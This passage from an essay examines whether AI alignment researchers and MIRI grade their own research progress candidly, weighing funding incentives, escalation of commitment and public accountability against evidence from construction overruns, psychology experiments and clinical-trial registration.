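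The forecasts also differ in kind. Some concern a blog post or a summer programme, which depend on time and money. Among the forecasts about research results, only ARC's mostly came true, and the work was already far along when Neyman made that forecast.

In every miss in the middle column, less happened than the researcher expected. Much of this pattern comes from the form of the forecasts, so it is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks. Someone who promises a paper by spring can be wrong only if the paper doesn't appear by then, since a paper in January counts as a success. Errors in the other direction can appear only in forecasts that something probably won't happen, like those in the first two rows of the grant table. Wentworth's 40% is the only such forecast in this set.

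This forecast is also the only one with both a probability and a reasonably clear outcome, so the Brier score for these agendas is calculated from it alone. If the field did not converge, the score is 0.16. If one reads "primarily" loosely and counts the field as having converged, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The first score is better than Open Philanthropy's average, and the second is much worse.

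The missing probabilities also make it harder to compare the researchers with students. The students finished only 37% of their academic tasks on time, but the main problem with their forecasts was that they had been 74% sure they would. Wentworth may have been only 40% sure of his algorithms when he wrote "expect/hope". On the largest question, Christiano's 10% for ARC is far more modest than any of the students' forecasts.

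### Who starts an agenda, and who reports on it

Even a much longer list would have a selection problem. Suppose 100 people consider working on an agenda that really has a 10% chance of success. Twenty of them put the chance at 20%, sixty at 10% and twenty at zero, so their average is right. But if only those who say 20% think the work is worth starting, everyone who starts will be twice as optimistic as they should be, even though the group as a whole had no bias towards optimism. Students have to write a thesis whether or not they expect it to go well, so selection affects their forecasts much less.

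This kind of selection makes the people who publish forecasts more optimistic than their peers. Another kind makes their record look better than it is, because someone who quietly drops an agenda may never write a report about it. In the thesis study, the course coordinator recorded every submission, so the four students who hadn't finished still counted as late. Nobody keeps such a record for alignment research. The closest substitute is Arb Research's annual review of the field. Comparing its editions would show which agendas have disappeared, but not what their founders had expected.

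Wentworth, Byrnes and Kosoy are included largely because they keep publishing reviews of their own work. Researchers who do that may be more careful forecasters than those who don't, or just more willing to show their mistakes publicly.

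## Does the need for funding make self-grading less candid?

Researchers who publish reviews of their own work usually know that their donors will read the reviews. A researcher who is frank about a bad year could lose the next grant, but could also convince a donor that they are honest. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who the donors are and what they ask to see.

### Who pays, and what they ask for

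The largest funder of technical AI safety research is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its technical safety team made over $150 million of grants in 2025, according to MATS's fellowship description, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which had a budget of about $40 million, offered grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million for projects expected to last six months to two years. Wentworth thought his plan would take about eight years. A researcher who funded an eight-year plan with two-year grants would have to apply four times before the plan was due to succeed.

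The call also gave theorists whose agendas could be described in more than one way a reason to choose the description Open Philanthropy would prefer. It listed 21 research areas and marked the favourites, including estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, which is very close to ARC's work. But it set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence. These priorities may still be sensible.

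The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project with other governments, foundations and AI companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported total funding of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and more than 800 applications for the first 60 grants. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million. Applicants list their deliverables with a timeline, and AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees have reported on their milestones. At the end, AISI staff check whether the project achieved all the agreed outcomes. AISI's *Grants* sets similar terms for its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 for work on AI security and safety.

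The Long-Term Future Fund, a small fund that collects donations and regrants them, gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021, according to its managers Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The fund published descriptions of its grants, some of them very detailed, but showed them to the grantees first, and two of the 34 asked for no public report. It also offered to refer applicants to private donors if public reporting would be a problem (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). This protects applicants' privacy but gives outsiders an incomplete record.

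Individual donors can rarely insist on milestones. About 350 of them gave MIRI $1.8 million in its 2025 fundraiser, presumably relying mostly on what MIRI had published. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main backer of Coefficient Giving, gave it $10 million. A donor who gives that much can ask questions in private.

### Reasons to hide a failure, and reasons to admit it

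Fewer than one in thirteen applicants won a grant in the Alignment Project's first round. In a competition like that, an applicant who honestly gives a theory a 10% chance of working competes with people who give no odds. The competition also gives someone whose last project failed a reason to call it "promising groundwork".

But alignment theory is a small field, and its researchers apply repeatedly to the same few funders. A funder who discovers that a researcher has hidden a failure can reject their applications for years, and one who values honesty can reward it.

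To see when honesty pays, suppose a researcher's project has failed. The numbers here are invented. The chance of another grant is 60% if the funder never learns about the failure, 40% if the researcher admits it, and 10% if the funder finds out some other way. If d is the probability that the funder finds out, a researcher who hides the failure has a chance of

0.6 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.6 − 0.5d

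The researcher does better by being honest only if the funder would uncover more than 40% of hidden failures.

That condition is hard to meet in theoretical work, where failures can be hard to see because a definition that turned out to be useless may never appear in print. Funders sometimes know more than the public. Open Philanthropy's staff often write down probabilities for what a grant will achieve, as Prieto's review of their forecasts showed, so they may have forecasts for an agenda whose researchers never published any.

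Researchers also have less to gain from a reputation for candour if they doubt that the funder will run another round. When AISI announced the first 60 grants, it said the next round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to run other academic grants.

### Exaggeration in other fields

The best-known evidence that people distort forecasts to get money comes from construction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth about $90 billion, with the estimates governments had used when deciding to build them. Almost nine in ten projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% overall and 45% for railways.

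Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest cost estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that the errors would shrink as planners learned from experience. But overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. The researchers concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, meaning that promoters deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved.

The size and direction of the overruns alone do not prove this. The thesis students in the planning-fallacy experiments had no project to sell, yet they took 64% longer than they predicted. Selection can also produce overruns without anybody lying. Suppose three engineers honestly estimate the costs of three equally good bridges at £80 million, £100 million and £120 million, and each bridge will actually cost £100 million. A government that picks the lowest estimate will overrun it by 25%. Similarly, funders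 who choose the most promising of 800 applications will tend to pick over-optimistic ones.

Evidence of intent has to come from other sources. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues cited Martin Wachs, who interviewed people involved in planning American public transport and concluded that they had knowingly produced misleading forecasts.

For *Artifice or Integrity in the Marketization of Research Impact?* (2017), Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics at one British and one Australian university about the statements in which funding applicants had to describe the future benefits of their research. Interviewees admitted that they and their colleagues embellished these statements, and some called them made-up stories. They blamed the competition for money, and many thought nobody could honestly predict such benefits. A small set of interviews can't show how common the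 practice is, and the academics were talking about benefits to society, not the chance of proving a theorem. But alignment theorists write much the same kind of statement when they have to explain how a definition of agency will make AI safer.

### What MIRI wrote when it was raising money

MIRI has described its alignment research both while raising money and while not. It ran fundraisers in December 2019 and December 2025. It did not run one in December 2020, when it admitted that its 2017 programme had failed, or in December 2024, when it published a short update instead (MIRI, 2024).

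| Account | Fundraiser | How it described its alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2019 | Yes, for $1 million | "Slower than expected", but on "a productive track" |
| MIRI, December 2020 | No | "Largely failed" |
| MIRI, December 2024 | No, though it welcomed donations | "Far too slowly to prevent disaster" |
| MIRI, December 2025 | Yes, for $6 million | Its former main focus, with no verdict |

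Both blunt verdicts come from years without a fundraiser, as one would expect if asking for money made MIRI less candid. But there are only four accounts, and if the two blunt verdicts were distributed among them at random, both would fall in the two years without a fundraiser one time in six. The pattern is even weaker evidence if one decided after the fact which wordings count as blunt.

The 2019 appeal was also fairly candid. MIRI reported that it had hired eight of the roughly ten research staff it had aimed for, with a ninth about to start. Soares said he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and that he had expected exciting results sooner. But he still expected them "reasonably soon", and MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. A year later it was scaling the work back. This is consistent with either an optimistic sales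 pitch or an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong.

By December 2020, MIRI was financially secure enough to be blunt. It had received about $6.4 million: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and about $1.1 million from others. Its spending was slightly more than $7.4 million, but it told LessWrong readers that its funding situation was good.

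Still, the lack of a fundraiser may have been a result of the failure, not the reason MIRI admitted it, since an organisation that has just lost confidence in its main project has little to put in an appeal. MIRI's *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020) called off a previously announced fundraiser. The following month, MIRI explained that it already had strong support, but also that its research was in transition and that it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

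MIRI's wording also varied while its finances stayed the same. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used the milder version about "less concrete progress" in the same month as the "largely failed" verdict. MIRI was running no fundraiser at the time, so fundraising can't be why it softened the wording.

The 2024 update and the 2025 appeal are easier to compare, because MIRI had already changed its strategy before it wrote either of them. In 2024, MIRI had planned a fundraiser but found that its $16 million of reserves would last just over two years. It wrote in the update that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone far too slowly. A year later, it expected to end December with $10 million, $6 million short of its two-year target. In that appeal, MIRI wrote that from 2000 to about 2022 its main focus had been technical research to make smarter-than-human AI possible without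 catastrophe. It did not say how the research had gone. The sentence also left out the years before MIRI turned to alignment, which MIRI had openly described in January 2024.

This too has an innocent explanation. MIRI wanted the money for public communication and policy work, so donors had less need to know how the old research had turned out. The earlier admission also did not hurt MIRI by 2024. MIRI now argues that governments should halt the race to superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it. The slow progress of alignment research supports that argument, so MIRI can gain by admitting that its old approach failed.

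MIRI's 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its $6 million target. In its June 2026 account, MIRI stated that it had missed the target, but also called the result "the strongest fundraising outcome in MIRI's history". By then the shortfall no longer mattered, because Moskovitz and an anonymous donor had given another $12.9 million. MIRI could hardly have hidden the miss anyway, since the target had been public from the start.

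None of these pairs can establish that the need for money changed what MIRI wrote, because its beliefs, strategy and audience changed at the same times as its finances. Many organisations can't be compared this way because they review their work and ask for money in the same text. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group whose subjects include how AI systems might cooperate or come into conflict, combined its annual review with an appeal for $400,000.

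Donors did not obviously punish MIRI for its admission in 2020 either. MIRI later said that "major support" in 2020 and 2021 was why it had needed no fundraiser for years. But it has also noted that donors with cryptocurrency tend to give more during booms. Since 2021 was a boom year, the support may have had little to do with MIRI's candour.

### Reviews by an outside manager

Some funders don't leave it to researchers to judge their own progress. The British research agency ARIA, which has paid for part of Kosoy's work, took this approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme meant to provide guarantees about a system's safety by combining AI with mathematical models and proofs.

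ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered £14.2 million to three to six teams that would build the programme's software. The projects would last 27 or 30 months, with light quarterly reports. After 12 months, ARIA would make a "go/no-go" decision to let a team continue, change its direction or close the project. ARIA said in advance what it would look at. For example, the teams building the core software had to show that they could work out what the programme's mathematicians needed from it. A team can meet or miss a target like that within a year, long before anyone knows whether the whole programme will work.

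The biggest change came before any of those reviews was due. The projects were to start in June 2025, which put the reviews in about June 2026, but ARIA had already announced a change of course in its report for the year to March 2026. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists an £18 million machine-learning part as "cancelled as part of a strategic pivot". ARIA attributed the pivot to rapid progress in AI, not to poor work by a team. So the programme shows that an outside manager can cancel work, but it is not yet evidence that go/no-go reviews make researchers more candid.

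ARIA also has to account for its own decisions, and because it depends on a government budget, it has some of the same incentives as the researchers it funds. The highlights in its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), which it presented to Parliament, describe "pivoting elements" of the programme to strengthen its technical foundations, while the web page uses the plainer word "cancelled".

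The US energy research agency ARPA-E has used this kind of management for longer. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) contrasts it with ordinary public grants, where staff seldom intervene. ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, or cut or extend its budget and timeline. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reported that a manager can quickly end a project that fails to progress. The agency expects more failures than less risky programmes have. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think the approach suits research with a definite mission on early-stage technologies. Agent foundations has a mission, but it may be at too early a stage even for this approach, since its researchers are often still looking for the right question.

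An outside manager can end a project without waiting for researchers to admit it is failing, but that power also gives researchers a reason to withhold bad news. ARPA-E's managers can also change a project's milestones while it is running, according to the National Academies' assessment of the agency. This is often good management, but unless someone keeps a record of the original milestones, a project that missed its first target and met a revised one will look like a success.

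### Payment after the work

Under retroactive funding, a donor pays for finished work. The researcher doesn't need to promise anything, so they can exaggerate only the value of the result, which the donor can inspect.

ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge worked partly like this, since ARC paid for the best ideas even though none of them solved the problem. It made more than one award for every four proposals, so a useful partial idea had a reasonable chance of earning something. But entrants could write a proposal fairly quickly. A $50,000 prize for a theorem is worth only $5,000 on average to a researcher with a 10% chance of proving it, who would also have to live on savings for however long the attempt took. Retroactive payment therefore suits short pieces of work, or people who already have an income.

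AISI's monthly payments in arrears are a compromise, since researchers don't have to wait years for their money but do have to report on milestones before they receive it. This could replace one distortion with another, because an applicant may promise large final benefits to win the grant, then propose easy milestones to make sure of the payments. AISI's experts help shortlisted applicants refine their plans and could notice this, but the first grants are too recent to show whether they do.

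### Money that survives a closed project

A researcher with a grant for one project may lose the rest of the money by admitting that the project has failed. Suppose someone has a two-year grant of $200,000 and concludes after a year that their idea has a 5% chance of working, while a new idea has a 20% chance. If stopping means returning $100,000, they will probably continue with the old idea and describe it hopefully. If they can keep the money, they can admit the failure and switch, which makes a useful result four times as likely at no extra cost to the donor.

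ARIA protected some of its teams in roughly this way. In an update on its *Safeguarded AI* page, it promised the teams working on the programme's mathematical foundations and software that the pivot would not change their contracts or funding.

General support, which funds an organisation rather than a particular project, makes failure even easier to admit. Open Philanthropy offered it to existing research nonprofits in its 2025 call. Because MIRI's money wasn't tied to one project, its leaders could admit in 2020 that their main research had failed and move people to other work. MIRI still planned to spend $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021. But it had no go/no-go review at which an outsider would have asked what it had promised to achieve by then, so the public learned of the failure only when MIRI's own leaders decided that the programme had failed.

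## Does committing in public make researchers more candid or more defensive?

Publishing a forecast makes it harder for the author to forget or quietly change it, but it also gives them more reason to defend it. Researchers who admit a failure can lose a grant, and if they recommended the project in public, they also have to tell their readers that the recommendation was wrong.

### Sticking with a bad decision

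Psychologists call continuing to invest in a course of action while its results get worse escalation of commitment. In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a manager deciding how a fictional company should invest. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

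Students gave a division more of the new money if they had originally chosen it themselves, and also if it had since done badly. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it the most. The usual explanation is self-justification, because continuing to fund the division let them avoid admitting that choosing it had been a mistake.

This result has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment online with 400 people. On average, they gave the first division these amounts out of the $20 million:

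| Results of the first division | Participant had chosen it | Another officer had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Declined further | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People again favoured a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, and the effect of having chosen the division was no larger when results were bad. Even those who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the money.

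*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no escalation among 365 people, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a web page that tracks replications of Staw's study, lists this failure to replicate and one mixed result. Dhanda and colleagues tried to repeat a different experiment, in which people decided whether to continue a $10 bet that a bus would come soon. Their replication did not reproduce the reported effect of having made the bet oneself rather than taken it over from a friend.

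There is better evidence that people persist because of what they have already invested. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people who have already put in more money and time tend to escalate more. A theorist who has worked on one idea for five years has invested a lot of time in it. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* also cites research in which people gave inflated ratings to employees they had been responsible for hiring. Rating those employees is more like self-grading than dividing up an imaginary budget is.

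An audience may make less difference than one would expect. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that people were as likely to escalate their commitment to an earlier decision in private as in public. They suggested that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them, so they don't need an actual observer. In the same experiments, observers entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with their earlier decision. This trust was partly deserved, since people who had escalated later returned 15% more money than people who had not.

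Umphres (2020) found something similar in four experiments and a replication for his doctoral dissertation, with 2,754 American adults in all. People who continued after an earlier investment seemed more competent, warm and confident to others than people who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A researcher who drops a failing agenda may therefore lose some respect even if dropping it was the right decision.

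Nobody has tested any of this on theoretical research agendas. The experiments are about investments and short tasks, and most look at a single decision, whereas a theorist decides again every few months whether to continue. Staw's students could see from the accounts that a division was losing money, but a theorist who has gone three years without a theorem may be on the wrong track or six months from proving one.

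Escalation is also hard to spot in a real agenda, because one needs to know what someone with the same evidence but no responsibility for the agenda would do. For Wentworth's agenda, the closest comparison is with Jenner and his fellow reviewers, who were much less optimistic than he was. But the same gap could arise without any escalation if optimists are more likely to start new agendas. Sleesman, describing a later review of real cases, names positivity as the one factor that appeared consistently across them. The cases included entrepreneurs with failing ventures, climbers in bad weather on Everest, and an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade. Researchers also more or less need positivity to start work on an unsolved problem.

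Byrnes's choices show that persistence can be hard to interpret. In *My AGI safety research*, he reports that he left neuroscience because he sensed diminishing returns, although he had just had his greatest success there. He is staying with the alignment problem after a slow year. He had always meant the neuroscience to help solve that problem, so he had a good reason to continue even if he had never published a plan, but an observer could take his persistence for escalation of commitment.

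### Answering for the reasoning or for the result

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a research review, distinguishes between having to explain how one reached a decision (process accountability) and having to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Process accountability tends to improve people's judgement, while outcome accountability tends to make them defend what they have already done.

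For example, suppose a theorist's definition of "goal" turned out to be useless. If asked why they expected it to work on real networks, the theorist may have a good answer even though the definition failed, and so can discuss the failure openly. A theorist asked only whether the definition worked has more reason to argue that it nearly did.

According to Lerner and Tetlock, people are most self-critical if they learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed and cares about accuracy. People who have already committed to a position are more likely to put their effort into justifying it.

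Wentworth's readers on LessWrong meet some of these conditions, since many of them know the subject and ask about his reasoning. But he was already working on abstraction before he published "The Plan", so their questions came after he had chosen his topic. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that such readers would influence his new projects more than his choice of topic. He did abandon the image editor within months and stay with abstraction, which fits this, but he would have done the same if abstraction really is the bottleneck.

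Outcome accountability can work well for forecasters who get frequent feedback. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for their accuracy forecast better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. These forecasters answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right. A theorist with one forecast due in eight years would hardly benefit, but one who makes several small forecasts every year might benefit more.

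People can also avoid scrutiny by controlling the information that triggers it. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that escalation of commitment in commercial lending fell when the bank monitored its lenders more closely or gave a loan to a different lender. But some lenders resisted reporting that a borrower had become riskier, and went on to escalate their commitment to that borrower. An alignment researcher can avoid scrutiny more easily by forecasting "significant progress", because nobody can say when that is overdue. If readers criticise only the researchers whose forecasts are clear enough to fail, others will learn to write vaguer ones.

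### What advance commitments do in science

Some scientists now commit themselves in writing before they know their results. In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods first and promises to publish the study whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

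Greater honesty does not explain all of this gap. Many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, and researchers may choose to register a report when they doubt the hypothesis. But even among the registered reports of original research, only about half supported the hypothesis. The most plausible explanation is that researchers leave many negative results out of ordinary papers, or look for an analysis that turns out positive.

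Clinical trials are a less encouraging example. Researchers are supposed to register what they will measure before a trial starts, so that they can't later report only the favorable results. For the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had specified in advance. They found discrepancies serious enough to need a correction in 58 of the trials (87%). On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

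The COMPare team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some of the trials' researchers replied, and the team found in a separate analysis that many of them had misstated the rules for reporting outcomes. These researchers had made written commitments, often failed to keep them, and in many cases defended themselves when the team pointed this out.

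The main difference is who compares the finished work with the plan. In a registered report, the journal has already approved the plan and checks the finished paper against it. In most of the trials that COMPare examined, the journals had published the papers despite the changes, and outsiders found the changes only by checking the original documents. Annual posts by alignment theorists are closer to the trials, because anyone can look up an old post but nobody is responsible for doing so.

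Theorists could borrow part of the registered-report method for their experiments. For instance, before starting on the image editor, Wentworth and Lorell could have written down which edits would count as a success and how many had to work. Readers would then have known from the start that the standard was higher than in 2022. This would be much harder to do in a search for new definitions, where a researcher often doesn't know what to test until the work is nearly finished.

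### Readers who quote old forecasts

In 2024, the reader quoted the 2022 update back at Wentworth and prompted him to explain why he had graded the two image experiments so differently. This useful explanation had not appeared in his annual posts.

A year later, a reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* quoted the whole passage where Wentworth had described his two possible futures, and asked how his timelines had changed. The reader suggested a third possibility, in which AI keeps improving but needs about five more years before it can improve itself. Nobody has replied to the comment.

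The complaint about Wentworth's slow progress, posted under the 2025 update, started a long discussion, but much of it was about whether a small edit could give a mind a new goal. One participant imagined a person alone on an island for 50 years and asked what edit would keep them working on a single problem in number theory. This argument was about the plan's second step and produced no new estimate of when the research would be finished.

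Wentworth's silence is weak evidence of defensiveness, because he may have been busy and had no obligation to answer every comment. Readers also overlooked the forecast that was easiest to grade, his 40% chance that the field would converge on decoding networks. Its deadline had passed, but nobody who commented on the 2024 or 2025 update asked about it. Commenters asked about whatever interested them most, which makes comments a poor way to check a forecaster's record.

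Better-informed readers got further in evaluating the research, as Jenner's review of Wentworth's agenda and Matolcsi's posts about ARC show. Few readers will do that much unpaid work, and MIRI's secrecy made such a review impossible for the 2017 programme.

### An estimate revealed after a good year

If researchers are more likely to disclose private estimates that are going well, the published ones will look more accurate than the full set. Wentworth made his eight-year estimate privately in 2021 and first disclosed it in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, after a year in which he thought he had stayed on schedule. He might well have disclosed it after a bad year too.

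Suppose 100 researchers each make a private estimate, and after a year half of them are on schedule. If 90% of those on schedule mention their estimate but only 30% of the others do, readers will see 45 estimates that are on track and 15 that aren't. Even if no researcher lies, three quarters of the published estimates will be on track, compared with half of all the estimates.

Wentworth based his eight-year estimate on his gut feeling about the rate of progress, and a year later he judged, also by gut feeling, that he was on schedule. The second judgement was therefore not an independent check on the first. An unusually optimistic person could make both sincerely and be wrong both times.

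Memory may add another bias. Umphres proposed that people become more confident in their earlier judgements in hindsight because they forget the evidence against those judgements. If so, a researcher who recalls an old private estimate may sincerely remember having better reasons for it than they did. A dated note from the time would help correct this, even if the researcher kept it private until later.

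Wentworth disclosed his eight-year estimate late, but that was still better than never disclosing it. Since 2022, readers have been able to see that his updates no longer mention the number, which they could not have noticed if he had kept it to himself.

### Does the forum reward candour?

LessWrong readers often praise people for examining their own work in public. One commented on the 2022 update that annual reflections by someone working full time on an alignment approach had been "sorely lacking". Such praise gives researchers a reason to publish reviews, and it could make up for some of the respect they lose by changing course.

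Researchers are praised for the habit of writing reviews, and they can earn that praise without admitting anything painful. In the 2022 update, Wentworth asked how the plan was going and immediately answered "Pretty well!" He stated the miss on algorithms clearly, but much further down, in a section on progress and mistakes. A reader could easily have come away remembering a good year and an author who seemed honest about it.

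Researchers have also praised others just for publishing a plan. In a post that a colleague wrote up for them, Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to describe its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with the approach. They thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had said what it was, and they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. An organisation can earn this kind of approval without later reporting how its plan went.

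Readers who want to reward candour could give more weight to admissions that an author could easily have avoided. Kosoy had to say something when she cancelled her mentorship programme, because applicants were waiting for an answer. Wentworth said in 2024 that he had largely given up on a paradigm for the field, even though the forecast had two years left to run and he could have kept saying it might still come true.
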